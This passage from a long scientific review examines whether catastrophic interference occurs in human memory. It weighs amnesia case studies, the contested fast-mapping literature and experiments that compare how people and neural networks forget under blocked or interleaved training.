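Another explanation is that the damaged hippocampus still contributes to learning. In the group of 18, its volume was 38% to 72% of normal. In the first three cases, which Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues reported in 1997, it was 43% to 61% of the average for healthy people. H.M. and E.P. had much less hippocampal tissue left.

But the volume that remains can overstate how much of the hippocampus still works. Jeffrey Gold and Squire estimated that a loss of about 40% of its volume probably means that almost all its neurons have died and the remaining tissue does little. By that standard, most of the first three cases had hardly any working hippocampus, though some people in the larger group had lost less volume than that.

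Brain scans suggest that Jon's remaining hippocampal tissue was at least somewhat active. He remembers a few events in his life and knows about many others only as facts, and his hippocampus was more active when he thought about the events he remembered. Among other patients with developmental amnesia, those whose hippocampus had shrunk more had poorer recall but not poorer recognition. The surviving tissue may therefore contribute to recall, but neither finding shows that Jon used it to build his vocabulary. The cortex around the hippocampus, which seems to be intact in these patients, is at least as likely to have supported that learning.

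### A shield, or a way to learn quickly?

H.M.'s vocabulary is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which the cortex loses its old knowledge wholesale as soon as the hippocampus stops protecting it. Jon's case also counts against that version, because he learned thousands of words with a badly damaged hippocampus and the new words did not wipe out the old ones.

The two-system theory makes a narrower claim, that the cortex learns slowly and relies on the hippocampus for fast learning. H.M.'s trouble with rare words and E.P.'s 48 trials fit this well. Jon's case is harder to interpret because he learned half of a set of facts within six trials, which is slow for a healthy person but very fast compared with H.M. His remaining hippocampus, the cortex around it, or the fit between the new facts and his good general knowledge could explain this, so his case is weak evidence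 for or against the theory.

According to the theory, fast learning in the cortex would be dangerous, but these experiments were not designed to detect the damage it might do. In the study by Butters and colleagues, patients learned one list of business terms, sometimes perfectly, and then moved on to two more. The researchers did not report retesting them on the first list afterwards.

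## Has catastrophic interference been shown in human declarative memory?

In *Neocortical catastrophic interference in healthy and amnesic adults*, Merhav, Karni and Gilboa (2014) taught people names for unfamiliar objects, gave some of the objects a second name, and then tested memory for both names. They reported catastrophic interference in healthy young adults and in three people with amnesia.

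This is the only known report of catastrophic interference in human declarative memory. It depends on fast mapping, an unusual way of learning names, and researchers still disagree about whether adults have any special ability to learn this way.

### Learning a name by elimination

In fast mapping, a person learns a new name incidentally, by inferring which unfamiliar object it refers to. The idea comes from research on children. In 1978, Carey and Bartlett showed young children a red tray and an olive one and asked them to bring the "chromium" one, not the red one. Children who knew the word "red" could infer that "chromium" meant the other colour, and some still knew something about the word a week later. But in 2008, Horst and Samuelson found that two-year-olds chose the right object but did not retain its name unless the experimenter held up the object and named it again.

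Sharon, Moscovitch and Gilboa adapted the procedure for adults in 2011. Zaiser (2020), in *Fast Mapping*, describes one of their trials. A person reads and hears the question "Is the numbat's tail pointed up?" and then sees two pictures, a zebra and an animal they don't recognise. They know what a zebra is, so the numbat must be the other animal. They look at its tail and answer yes or no. Nobody tells them that a memory test will follow.

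For comparison, the same people learned other names by explicit encoding. They saw one unfamiliar object at a time, with an instruction such as "Remember the numbat." Ten minutes later, and again after a week, they saw a name with three pictures and had to choose the matching one.

Four people with amnesia, whose damage was mainly to the hippocampus, did no better than chance on the names they had tried to memorise. On the names they had learned by fast mapping, they did as well as healthy controls, even after a week. The controls did better on the names they had tried to memorise than on those learned by fast mapping. Two other patients, with damage to the anterior temporal lobe, a region important for general knowledge, did not benefit from fast mapping. Sharon and colleagues therefore concluded that fast mapping lets the cortex learn names quickly without the hippocampus.

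If they were right, learning a second name for an animal by fast mapping should also risk overwriting the first. The two names overlap heavily, and the two-system theory predicts that fast learning in the cortex will overwrite similar knowledge.

### Two names for one object

Merhav and colleagues tested this prediction with the A–B, A–C design, using an unfamiliar object as the cue (A) and two names as the responses (B and C). In their first experiment, 100 young adults learned names either by fast mapping or by explicit encoding. Some were given competing names for the same objects about five minutes later, and others after 22 hours. Everyone took a four-choice recognition test 24 hours after the original learning.

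The competing names caused catastrophic interference only in people who had used fast mapping, and only when the names came after 22 hours. Zaiser reports that people who had used explicit encoding showed no interference compared with a group that was given no competing names.

The second experiment compared three people with amnesia with 28 healthy controls. Participants learned the names of 20 objects, were given competing names for some of them five minutes later, and took the test the next day. *Little evidence for Fast Mapping (FM) in adults* (Cooper, Greve and Henson, 2018) gives the fullest published account besides the original. For objects with only one name, the patients did as well as the controls after fast mapping and worse after explicit encoding, as in Sharon's study. When an object had two names, they scored at chance on both.

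The patients' result resembles what the theory predicts for a cortex that learns quickly without protection. Merhav and colleagues concluded that an intact medial temporal lobe can prevent this kind of interference when the competing names come early.

### Did the controls keep the names?

Cooper and colleagues report that the controls in the second experiment were also at chance on the fast-mapped names of objects with two names, and stayed above chance only on names learned by explicit encoding. If so, the early competition did as much damage in people with a healthy hippocampus as in the patients, and the second experiment alone gives no evidence that the hippocampus protects fast-mapped names.

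The 28 controls are the proper comparison for the three patients. If the controls had kept the names that the patients lost, the result would have been direct evidence for the hippocampal explanation. Merhav and colleagues could still base their conclusion on the young adults in the first experiment, who did not show catastrophic interference after early competition, but those adults may have differed from the patients in age and general memory as well as in brain damage.

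Zaiser notes that two of the three patients had damage to the cortex of the medial temporal lobe as well as to the hippocampus. Even if the patients were more vulnerable to interference than healthy people, the experiment could not show that hippocampal damage alone was the cause.

### Why was later competition worse?

In the young adults, names learned by fast mapping became more vulnerable after a day. This is odd because memories usually become harder to disrupt with time, as they did in the experiments on motor learning and picture naming. Merhav and colleagues called the result "a paradoxical matter of time" in their paper's subtitle.

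The time between encountering the competing names and taking the test may partly explain this result. The early group had encountered those names almost a day before the test, and the delayed group about two hours before. In Mensink and Raaijmakers' model, a second answer competes most strongly soon after people have learned it. The competing names could therefore have made the original ones harder to retrieve without erasing them.

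However, recent names should also have been easy to recognise. Zaiser says catastrophic interference in this design should leave people unable to recognise either name. If the young adults lost both, competition from the newer names cannot fully explain the loss. An experimenter could separate the effects of age and recency by keeping the 22-hour gap but waiting another day before the test.

Alternatively, the hippocampus may help healthy people tell the two lessons apart when they come close together, but its record of the first lesson may fade by the next day. This would fit the different effects of early and delayed competition in young adults, but it would not explain why the controls in the second experiment did so badly after only five minutes.

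### How far was there to fall?

To count strictly as catastrophic interference, a loss must be abrupt and must reduce performance to the level of people who never learned the material. The patients' loss was abrupt enough, since they fell from normal performance to chance after one short session of competing names. They still remembered fast-mapped names that had no competitors, so neither their amnesia nor the passage of a day can explain the loss by itself.

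But people learn few names by fast mapping. In Cooper and colleagues' data, healthy older adults scored 54% on a three-choice test after fast mapping and 76% after explicit encoding. Guessing gives 33%, so if they guessed every name they didn't know, they knew about 31% of the names after fast mapping and 64% after explicit encoding. McCloskey and Cohen's network, by contrast, answered all its sums correctly before it started to get them wrong.

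Even 31% may be too high. Cooper, Greve and Henson (2019), in *Response to commentaries on our review of Fast Mapping in adults*, point out that people can sometimes guess the answer from the name. Someone who has never heard of a mangosteen may notice "mango" and choose a fruit instead of an animal. People who had not studied the names used in Sharon's experiment scored nearly 40% when Smith and colleagues gave them the test. If the older adults could guess that well, they had learned only about 23% of the names.

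This kind of guessing makes both halves of the patients' result harder to interpret. Some of their apparently normal memory for names without competitors could have been good guessing, which does not require a hippocampus. And someone who never learned the names may not score near 25% on a four-choice test.

With only three patients, it is also hard to tell a total loss from a partial one. Suppose each patient was taught two names for each of ten objects, giving 30 answers per set of names. Guessing would produce an average of 7.5 correct answers, give or take about 2.4. If the patients still remembered a tenth of the names, they would get about 9.75 right, which is within the normal range for guessing. If they had started with 31% of the names, their expected score before the loss would have been only about 14.5.

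The study also cannot show that the names were gone from memory. Failing a recognition test, which the study used, is stronger evidence of loss than failing a recall test, and the patients took it almost a day after meeting the competing names. But they did not relearn the lost names, so the experiment could not detect savings, which is faster relearning of something that seems forgotten. The young adults who met competing names after 22 hours had only about two hours to recover before the test. Preschool children in Darby and Sloutsky's experiments recovered some seemingly lost memories over two days, and nobody knows whether these adults would have done the same.

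### Weak memories might simply break more easily

Merhav and colleagues took the difference between fast mapping and explicit encoding as a sign that the two use different memory systems. Cooper and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that people learn less by fast mapping and that interference may do more damage to poorly learned material.

Suppose, for example, that one memory system stores all the names, that people recognise a name if its memory has a strength of at least 5, and that a competing name reduces that strength by 3. A name learned by explicit encoding might start at 9 and fall to 6, so people would still recognise it and the experimenter would see no interference. A name learned by fast mapping might start at 6 and fall to 3, so it would seem to have disappeared even though it lost the same amount of strength.

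This explanation fits the young adults' results quite well. It doesn't by itself explain why delayed competition did more harm than early competition, but recent competing names could reduce a memory's effective strength more than older ones do.

The patients' results don't settle the question either. Even without competing names, the patients scored at chance after explicit encoding, so interference could not lower their scores any further. The experiment therefore could not show whether their fast-mapped memories were unusually fragile or just the only ones they had.

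For a better comparison, researchers could show the explicitly learned names more briefly or fewer times, until both methods produced the same starting score. If competing names then wiped out only the fast-mapped names, weak learning would no longer explain the difference.

### Why did both names disappear?

Simple overwriting should remove the old name and leave the new one. After its second lesson, the one-unit network gave exactly the right output for the new input but a badly wrong one for the old input. The patients, however, lost the old names and did not know the new ones either.

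A network can end up in a similar state if its training stops early, because it can lose the old answers before it learns the new ones, as McCloskey and Cohen's network did. Merhav and colleagues describe models in which catastrophic interference sometimes prevents new associations from forming. The patients' result is therefore compatible with overwriting if the competing names received enough practice to damage the old associations but too little to replace them.

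Proactive interference, which stopped Winocur and Weiskrantz's patients from learning new answers, is another possible explanation. In the fast-mapping experiment, the first name could have blocked the second while the second lesson made the first name harder to recognise.

The procedure may also have made the second name harder to learn. On the first trial, a person can work out that "numbat" refers to the unfamiliar animal because the other one is a zebra. If the same animal later appears with a different name, someone who remembers "numbat" can still rule out the zebra, but has reason to doubt that the new name refers to an animal that already has one.

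These explanations predict different effects of practice. If the patients were tested when the second names had only partly overwritten the first, more training on the second names should make them strong while the first names stay lost. If the old names were blocking the new ones, extra training should help much less, as happened with Winocur and Weiskrantz's word pairs.

### Does fast mapping bypass the hippocampus?

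The whole argument depends on Sharon's finding that patients can learn names this way, and other laboratories have had trouble reproducing it. Smith and colleagues closely followed the original procedure in 2014. Warren and Duff used a different version in the same year, and later tried it with Tranel in people who had undergone surgery on the temporal lobe. Elward and colleagues tested people with developmental amnesia in 2019. The patient studies, including Cooper and colleagues' own cases, compare as follows:

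| Study | Patients | Memory for names after fast mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Sharon and colleagues, 2011 | 4 with hippocampal damage | As good as controls, and better than after explicit encoding |
| Smith and colleagues, 2014 | 7 with hippocampal damage | Worse than controls in two experiments |
| Warren and Duff, 2014 | 4 with severe amnesia, 6 with mild amnesia | Severe cases at chance; mild cases no better than after explicit encoding |
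| Merhav and colleagues, 2014 | 3 with hippocampal damage | As good as controls for objects with one name |
| Warren, Tranel and Duff, 2016 | 6 after temporal lobe surgery | Near chance and worse than controls |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2018 | 3 with hippocampal damage | 46% correct, against 54% for controls |
| Elward and colleagues, 2019 | 3 with developmental amnesia | Worse than after explicit encoding |

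Both clearly positive results come from studies that Gilboa co-authored. All the studies had few patients, but the combined evidence is against a large and reliable benefit.

Warren and Duff's failure is less informative than some others because their procedure differed from the original. They told people that the study involved learning names, so the learning was not fully incidental. They also asked people to click on the numbat instead of answering a question about its tail, and gave them two free-recall tests before the recognition test. Zaiser argues that such changes could have removed the benefit. Healthy people usually do better with explicit encoding, but in this version they did equally well with both methods, which also suggests that it did not work like the original.

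Smith's first experiment is harder to dismiss because it kept the main features of Sharon's method. The patients learned nothing detectable with either fast mapping or explicit encoding. In a second experiment, the researchers showed patients 24 objects four times each, and they did better with explicit encoding than with fast mapping.

The original result could also have had other causes. Everyone in Sharon's study did the fast-mapping task before the explicit one, so that they would not try to memorise the names during fast mapping. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the earlier names may have interfered with the later ones, particularly in patients who are prone to proactive interference. Sharon and colleagues also did not swap the sets of names between the two methods, so one set may have been easier to guess.

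### Evidence from healthy brains

If fast mapping bypasses the hippocampus, older people whose hippocampus has shrunk should be less impaired at it than at ordinary memorising (explicit encoding). Greve, Cooper and Henson (2014), in *No evidence that ‘fast-mapping’ benefits novel learning in healthy Older adults*, compared 24 older adults with 24 younger ones. The older group did worse with both methods, and both groups did worse with fast mapping than with explicit encoding, by a similar amount. People with a larger hippocampus remembered more names whichever way they had learned them. The size of the anterior temporal lobe was not detectably related to how many names people remembered.

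Brain imaging gives some support to the view that fast mapping differs from explicit encoding. In *Decoding the Formation of New Semantics*, Atir-Sharon, Gilboa and colleagues (2015) scanned 40 young adults while they learned names. Activity patterns in the anterior temporal lobe predicted which names people would later remember after fast mapping, but not after explicit encoding. Patterns in the hippocampus predicted later memory with both methods.

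The anterior temporal lobe may therefore contribute more to fast mapping, but in healthy people the hippocampus seems to take part too, which makes the young adults' catastrophic interference harder to explain. If their hippocampus had also recorded the original names separately from the competing ones, some of the original names should have survived. Either the hippocampus contributed too little to help, its separate codes did not protect the names, or the young adults still had the names in memory but could not retrieve them.

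In 2017, Himmer and colleagues found that people who had learned names through explicit encoding forgot some over 12 hours awake, but not over 12 hours that included sleep. After fast mapping, sleep made no difference, which might suggest that the cortex had already stored the names with little help from the hippocampus. But the group that forgot had started with the highest scores, and Cooper and colleagues think the pattern could have arisen because that group had more names to forget.

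Cooper, Greve and Henson (2019), in *Investigating Fast Mapping Task Components*, also tested whether the supposed components of fast mapping matter by removing the familiar object, the question that required an inference, or both. Healthy adults remembered no less without these features, and the simplest version tended to produce the best memory. This counts against the idea that learning by elimination gives healthy adults a special advantage. It is weaker evidence about patients, because in healthy adults the hippocampus could support memory for the simpler trials well enough to hide any benefit to learning in the cortex.

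### Is fragility a feature or an excuse?

Merhav and colleagues suggested that the replications may have failed because fast-mapped names are very sensitive to interference. If so, teaching too many names or showing extra pictures between learning and the test could destroy the benefit. Smith and colleagues, for example, had added a task in which people sorted objects into categories. In a 2019 commentary, Gilboa again argued that sensitivity to interference is an important feature of fast mapping. Zaiser's conditions for fast mapping to work include no overlap with earlier associations, incidental learning, active elimination and a familiar context.

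The argument is reasonable, since a fast-learning cortex should be vulnerable in this way. But it uses catastrophic interference to explain why other researchers failed to find fast mapping, and the evidence for that interference depends on fast mapping being real. The argument is circular unless researchers specify beforehand how much interference is too much for fast mapping to be detected.

Merhav's patients also provide some evidence against this defence. In the same session, they encountered competing names for some objects, and they then remembered the names of the objects that had only one name as well as controls did. The extra names did not erase everything they had learned by fast mapping, and the damage seemed to require two names for the same object. It is therefore unclear why a sorting task or a somewhat longer list would have erased everything Smith's patients had learned.

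Gilboa's group itself later used much longer lists with healthy people, including a list of 100 objects in a 2015 scanning study. Healthy people may tolerate longer lists than patients can. Researchers could test the theory directly by giving patients short and long lists, with and without overlapping names, and checking whether the benefit of fast mapping disappears where the theory predicts it should.

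Gilboa also questioned Cooper and colleagues' conclusion about their own three patients. One of them, P5, scored 54% after fast mapping and 50% after explicit encoding, which resembles the pattern in Sharon's patients. The difference was one name out of 24. Three of the 24 healthy older adults also did better with fast mapping, so chance or an unusual strategy could explain P5's result. The other two patients scored 46% and 38% after fast mapping, against 67% and 42% after explicit encoding.

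As a group, the three patients were 23 percentage points behind the controls after explicit encoding but only eight points behind after fast mapping. Cooper and colleagues warn that this smaller gap, which may resemble a partial version of Sharon's result, could be a floor effect, because the controls scored so low after fast mapping that the patients could not fall far behind. The same caution applies to a 2016 study by Korenic and colleagues, in which people with schizophrenia were closer to controls after fast mapping than after explicit encoding. However, a floor effect cannot explain why Sharon's patients scored higher after fast mapping than after explicit encoding.

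Cooper and colleagues do not dispute that interference could be important. They say other laboratories need to replicate the difference Merhav and colleagues found between the two methods, with controls for task order and the choice of names.

### What newer studies have tested

More recent studies have mostly looked for signs of fast mapping in healthy adults, often using tests that don't require remembering a name. In 2014, Coutanche and Thompson-Schill taught people made-up animal names such as "ganaxy" and then timed how quickly they could classify "galaxy" as natural or man-made. Learning a similar word should slow people down, but usually only after a night's sleep. Within ten minutes, people were slower if they had learned the names by fast mapping, but not if they had learned them by explicit encoding.

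The effect arose because people in the fast-mapping group responded unusually quickly to the comparison words. Responses to words such as "galaxy" were about as fast after fast mapping as after explicit encoding. Gurunandan, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence of fast mapping in healthy adults*, then tried to replicate the result in three experiments and failed.

Other studies are more favourable. Zaiser, Meyer and Bader (2021), in *High Feature Overlap and Incidental Encoding Drive Rapid Semantic Integration*, found that people quickly linked new names to existing knowledge when the unfamiliar object shared many features with the familiar one and they were not trying to learn. Chen, Wang and Yan (2023), in *More Stable Memory Retention of Novel Words Learned from Fast Mapping*, tested people at intervals from ten minutes to a year and a half and found that they retained fast-mapped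 words more stably. That result seems to count against the idea that such memories are fragile, although a memory can last well when nothing competes with it and still be vulnerable to interference from a second name.

Evidence from reaction times, even if it were reliable, would not be enough to show catastrophic interference in declarative memory. A new word can affect how quickly someone responds to "galaxy" even if they can't say what the new word means. Meyer, Haaf and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Integration After Fast Mapping*, suggest that fast mapping may leave traces of this kind even when people remember the items poorly. If this is fast mapping's main effect, researchers would have to show that people could consciously report the material before they lost it.

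Gaskell concludes that later studies have not found robust retention after fast mapping in hippocampal amnesia. At most, patients have retained names in limited circumstances, such as those in Merhav's experiment. The question is still open for healthy adults, though Coutanche (2026) argues from pooled results in *Meta-analytic evidence for fast mapping in healthy adults* that the effect is real. But healthy adults have a working hippocampus, so even a reliable effect in them would not show that the cortex can learn names quickly on its own, or that a second name would erase the first.

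## Do people and networks forget alike on the same task?

McCloskey and Cohen compared their network with people who had learned different material in a different experiment. Giving people and networks the same task makes the comparison fairer, and Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*. People did best after practising one rule at a time, but the same training made networks forget the first rule.

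### One rule at a time

In this experiment, people looked at pictures of trees and decided whether to plant each one. Each tree appeared with a picture of one of two gardens. In one garden, a tree's growth depended on how leafy it was, and in the other on how branchy it was. People weren't told this and had to work it out from the points they won or lost.

Everyone had 200 practice trials in each garden. One group finished all 200 in the first garden before moving to the second, while the others changed gardens every 20 trials, every two trials or at random. The final test used new trees, mixed the gardens at random and gave no feedback. The group that had changed gardens only once scored about half a standard deviation (0.47) higher than the group that had practised with a random mixture, even though the test's random order should have favoured the random-mixture group. It did better even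 on trials where the garden had just changed. People who had practised with a mixture were more likely to blur the two rules, for example by letting branches influence their choices where only leaves mattered.

A deep network learned from the same kind of pictures, with 10,000 trials per garden. It quickly learned both gardens when their trials were mixed. When the trials came in blocks, it learned the first garden, but its performance there fell back to chance after it trained on the second.

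A network that scores at chance may be consistently applying the wrong rule rather than guessing. In a follow-up with similar tasks, *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, a standard network trained in blocks treated the first task as if it were the second. Leafiness and branchiness varied independently, so a learner who used the branch rule in the leaf garden would be right about half the time.

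People clearly did not do this, or the group trained in blocks could hardly have come out ahead. They may still have forgotten something, which the main comparison could hide because it averages the scores for both gardens. Flesch and colleagues also excluded anyone who scored 55% or less on the test, but that is unlikely to have hidden many cases of network-like forgetting. Someone at chance in the first garden and 85% correct in the second would have averaged 67.5% and stayed in the analysis.

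Practising in blocks did not help with every rule. When growth depended on a combination of leaves and branches that was hard to put into words, all four groups scored about the same. People gained more from blocks if they already tended to sort the trees by leafiness and branchiness before the experiment. Flesch and colleagues gave a network a similar head start by first training it to reproduce pictures of trees without any gardens. It then forgot less of the first rule, although it still forgot a good deal. This fits Hetherington's earlier finding that relevant experience protects networks from forgetting, and adults come to the experiment with a lifetime of such experience.

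Blocked training can also help people learn about sequences of events. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, people read 200 short stories, each set in one of two cafés, and predicted what would happen next. They weren't told that the location determined which pattern the story followed. Blocked training helped people, although simulations had suggested that models without a way to keep the patterns apart would forget under blocked training and do almost perfectly with interleaved training. However, Habibi (2025), in *The influence blocked versus interleaved training*, concludes that people can benefit from either kind of training, and that how the context and stimulus are presented may matter as much.

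### Plants on a ring

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) challenge the view, suggested by these experiments, that people avoid the catastrophic interference seen in networks. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, they tested 305 adults online in sessions of about 35 minutes.

People learned where six imaginary plants grew on a ring in summer and in winter. The winter location was always the same angle (rule A) from the summer one, such as 120° clockwise. On each trial, people marked a plant's summer location, saw the right answer and then marked its winter location. They had to memorise each summer location, but could work out the winter ones once they knew the rule.

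After 120 trials, six new plants that followed rule B appeared, but people were not told that a new task had begun. Rule B was the same as rule A for 103 people, differed by 30° for 101, and differed by 180° for another 101. After 120 trials with the new plants, the old ones returned for a retest. People still saw the right answers for summer but not for winter, so they could not relearn rule A from feedback.

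Each person had a matching network, which received the same plants in the same order. Because networks learn more slowly than people, Holton and colleagues repeated each training phase 100 times for the networks. The networks had one input unit per plant, 50 hidden units and four output units for the coordinates of the two locations. They were linear, meaning each unit only added up its weighted inputs.

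When the rules differed by 30°, the networks applied rule B to the old plants at retest, as if they had lost rule A. When the rules differed by 180°, the networks went back to rule A with no interference.

People showed the same ordering. Holton and colleagues measured interference by estimating how much of each person's behaviour at retest followed rule B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.2 higher in the 30° group than in the 180° group. They found this difference in their first sample and again in a second one recruited to check it. The analysis left out 28 people who had never adopted rule B, because they had not done the new learning that was supposed to interfere.

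Transfer, the benefit that earlier learning brings to a new task, was also greater when the rules were similar. People who moved to a similar rule placed the new plants much more accurately at first than people who moved to the opposite rule. The similarity that helped them learn task B also made them more likely to apply task B's rule to task A by mistake.

These effects were far less alike in size. The networks' interference was all or nothing, while people's differed by a fifth of the scale. When the new plants were introduced, the networks lost 0.94 more accuracy in the 180° condition than when the rule stayed the same, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the opposite side of the ring, so they must have applied the old rule almost exactly. People lost only about 0.24 more, and their errors were scattered widely around the ring.

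### Why 30° does more damage than 180°

A small change of rule causes more forgetting than a large one because of how the network's hidden units come to represent the plants.

Each plant has its own input unit, so the inputs for old and new plants share no features. A network with a single layer of weights would therefore show no interference and no transfer. In a network with a hidden layer, however, all the plants share the output weights. After task A, these weights turn a hidden code into a summer location and a winter location separated by rule A.

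Suppose an old plant and a new one have the same summer location. The overlap between their correct outputs, measured by the dot product, is

1 + cos(difference between the rules).

The overlap is 1 plus the cosine of the difference between the two rules. The 1 comes from summer, where the answers agree, and the cosine comes from winter. The overlap is 2 for identical rules and 1.87 for rules 30° apart. It is 0 for rules 180° apart, because agreement in summer and disagreement in winter cancel out.

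At 30°, the existing output weights are almost right for the new plants. The network can quickly give those plants hidden codes of the kind it already uses. It then corrects the remaining error partly by adjusting the shared output weights, which also changes its answers for the old plants. At 180°, feedback about summer and feedback about winter push a new plant's hidden code equally hard in opposite directions. The network makes little progress until it develops a separate code, which leaves the old one unchanged.

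Holton and colleagues found signs of both processes. At 180°, learning stalled at first, and then the number of dimensions in the hidden code doubled. They also measured the angle between the codes for the two sets of plants. This angle is 0° when the codes share dimensions and 90° when they are fully separate. It was 0° for the similar rules and 90° for the opposite ones.

People could show the same ordering for a simpler reason. Many people in the 30° group may not have noticed that there were two rules, because applying rule A to a new plant gave an error about as large as people's ordinary errors, which still averaged 27° at the end of task A. In the 180° group, the same mistake puts the answer on the far side of the ring, which is hard to miss.

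The explanation also helps to reconcile the two experiments. Flesch's network forgot the first rule even though the two rules were unrelated, but the same kinds of trees appeared in both gardens and often needed different answers, much like the cues in an A–B, A–C list. Holton's plants were new, so the new answers conflicted much less with the old ones. Flesch's participants could also use a picture of the garden to work out which rule applied, whereas Holton's had only the plants.

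### Lumpers and splitters

At retest, most people in the 30° group leaned strongly towards one rule or the other, which the group average doesn't show. Of the 80 people who had learned rule B, 38 (47.5%) answered in line with it, and Holton and colleagues called them "lumpers". The other 42, the "splitters", went back to rule A.

The two groups already differed before the retest. Lumpers lost less accuracy when the new plants appeared. They also did better on one task A plant whose winter location they had never seen and had to infer from the rule. But they were worse at remembering the summer locations, which they could not infer from any rule, and at saying afterwards whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the experiment.

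Holton and colleagues reproduced these differences by changing the size of a network's initial weights. When the weights into the hidden layer start close to zero, the hidden units carry almost no information, and training builds only the code that the task requires. All the plants end up sharing a few dimensions of that code, so what the network learns about one applies to the others. When the weights start large, each plant has its own strong, random pattern of hidden activity, and the network can learn the plant's answers from that pattern without building a common code. As a result, it forgets less but also transfers little.

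The table compares the two groups of people with the two kinds of network, all in the 30° condition. Random answers would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Small initial weights | Large initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy when new plants appeared | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy for the plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
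| Accuracy for summer locations in task A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Interference at retest (1 = rule B only) | High | Low | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The last row does not test the comparison for people, because Holton and colleagues sorted participants into groups by their answers at retest. The other three rows are better evidence, because the sorting did not guarantee those differences. Lumpers were not simply paying more attention, because then they should also have remembered the summer locations better, and they did not.

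Still, the networks resemble people more in the direction of the effect than in its size. Networks with large initial weights barely beat chance on the plant without feedback, so they had learned almost nothing of the general rule, while splitters clearly understood some of it. Initial weight size also has no known counterpart in the brain, and Holton and colleagues did not scan anyone. They acknowledge that lumpers and splitters may behave differently on other tasks.

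The researchers also simulated networks with replay, with protection for important weights and with separate modules. None of these networks resembled the splitters, because the splitters' resistance to interference came with poor generalisation. This counts against the idea that replay protected the splitters, at least within half an hour. The medial temporal lobe may do more to separate memories over hours or days, but this experiment could not show that.

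Mirman and Spivey had reported a related difference in 2001. People learned lists of paired nonsense syllables, and those whose pairs followed a pattern showed significantly more retroactive interference than those whose pairs were arbitrary. Mirman and Spivey argued that catastrophic interference comes from learning by pattern, so it can affect people as well as networks. They reproduced the results with a network whose parts could adopt different strategies.

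Patterned lists resemble the ring task, where relying on the rule made people more prone to interference, but more interference need not mean total loss. The earlier word-list experiments showed that interference also affects arbitrary pairs, so learning by pattern is at most one source of interference in people.

### A lost rule or a chosen one?

Lumpers behaved like the networks that had overwritten rule A, but they might have remembered both rules and decided that the more recent one now applied to every plant. Nobody had told them that the experiment had two parts, and at retest they got no winter feedback to correct them.

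Holton and colleagues checked whether people's errors came from swapping between the two rules or from shifting to a new one. Some errors in the 180° group looked like swaps. Lumpers' answers instead clustered around a single angle close to rule B, which the researchers interpret as lumpers having updated one internal rule. The single cluster makes it unlikely that lumpers were swapping between rules, but someone who remembered rule A and consistently chose rule B would produce the same cluster.

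Lumpers may also have lost track of which plants belonged to which rule. When asked when a plant had first appeared, lumpers were right 75.5% of the time and splitters 90.2%. If lumpers guessed when unsure, they knew the answer for only about half the plants. Someone who doesn't recognise a plant as an old one has little reason to return to the old rule. That would be a failure to use the right cue, like the confusion between lists in people with amnesia.

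A better test would ask for both answers, as Barnes and Underwood did. At retest, the experimenter could explain that the rule had changed halfway through and ask people for the winter location under each rule. Lumpers who could give both would not have lost rule A. A relearning test would also help, but one piece of winter feedback reveals the whole rule, so savings would be hard to measure.

Even if people had lost rule A, it would be hard to say whether the loss met the criteria for catastrophic interference. The change was abrupt, and people whose rule stayed the same showed little interference, so new learning probably caused it. But a person who applied rule B precisely would miss each old location by only 30° and score 0.83 for accuracy, far above the 0.5 expected from someone who had never learned the task. The loss was therefore complete for many people when measured by which rule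 they used, but modest when measured by accuracy.

### Do other networks show the same pattern?

Holton's team used simple networks so that they could analyse them. The main results also held when the hidden units had a threshold, but a follow-up with a different kind of network gave less clear results.

Korte, Adriano and colleagues (*Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, 2026) trained recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back into themselves, on the schedules from Holton's 305 participants. With small initial weights, a single network lost the most accuracy on task A in the 180° condition, where Holton's networks had lost nothing. This is partly because using the wrong rule causes an error of up to 180° there and only 30° in the other condition. But the interference score, which does not depend on the size of the error, also rose in both conditions.

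The protection that opposite rules gave in Holton's experiment is therefore not a general property of networks. Korte's networks were nonlinear as well as recurrent, and the researchers scaled more of the networks' weights, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Only some networks share the human ordering.

Korte and colleagues also built a network with two modules, one for each set of plants, and it kept most of task A in every condition. But it had an advantage over the people because the researchers sent each plant to the right module. When both modules received every plant, the benefit of having two modules was weaker.

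Similarity between two tasks can hurt performance even when people practise them together. Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, taught 54 people to predict whether seeds would grow. Growth depended on sunlight and water for one type of seed and on the seed's position on a map for the other. The two tasks alternated unpredictably. People whose tasks had the same underlying structure got 60% right during training, while those whose tasks had different structures got 67%. The difference was no longer significant on a later test.

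Brain recordings suggested that this happened because, in the group with matching structures, activity patterns for the two tasks were alike at first and moved apart with practice. A network trained on similar tasks also took longer to separate them. In *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, Menghi and colleagues found that with blocked training a shared structure helped instead, but only when people learned the sunlight-and-water task first. Interleaving and similarity can each help or hurt people, so broad claims that people learn "like" or "unlike" networks are hard to defend.

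### Learning without changing the weights

A network can learn something new without changing its weights. In what is called in-context learning, a large language model that sees a few worked examples in its input can often solve the next problem in the same way. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, propose that people have a similar ability, based on working memory, alongside slower learning that resembles weight changes.

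One test of the idea used a sorting task. In an earlier experiment, people had learned categories better in blocks when a single feature defined them, and better mixed together when they had to combine two features. A network that could learn only by changing its weights always did better when the categories were mixed. When they came in blocks, it forgot the first while learning the second.

Russin and colleagues then trained a network on many sorting problems until it could solve new ones from examples in its input. The network could now learn both in context and by changing its weights, and it showed the same pattern as people. It solved the simple rules in context and learned them better when the examples came in blocks. It had difficulty solving the complicated rules in context, so it made more errors, which led to larger weight changes. As a result, it learned those rules better when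 the examples were mixed.

A second task gave a similar result. People learned where coloured animals belonged on a grid, but saw only nine of the 25 combinations. After blocked practice, 47 of 58 people could work out the rest, compared with 36 of 60 after mixed practice. The network again did better with blocked practice, as did two language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, whose weights did not change during the task.

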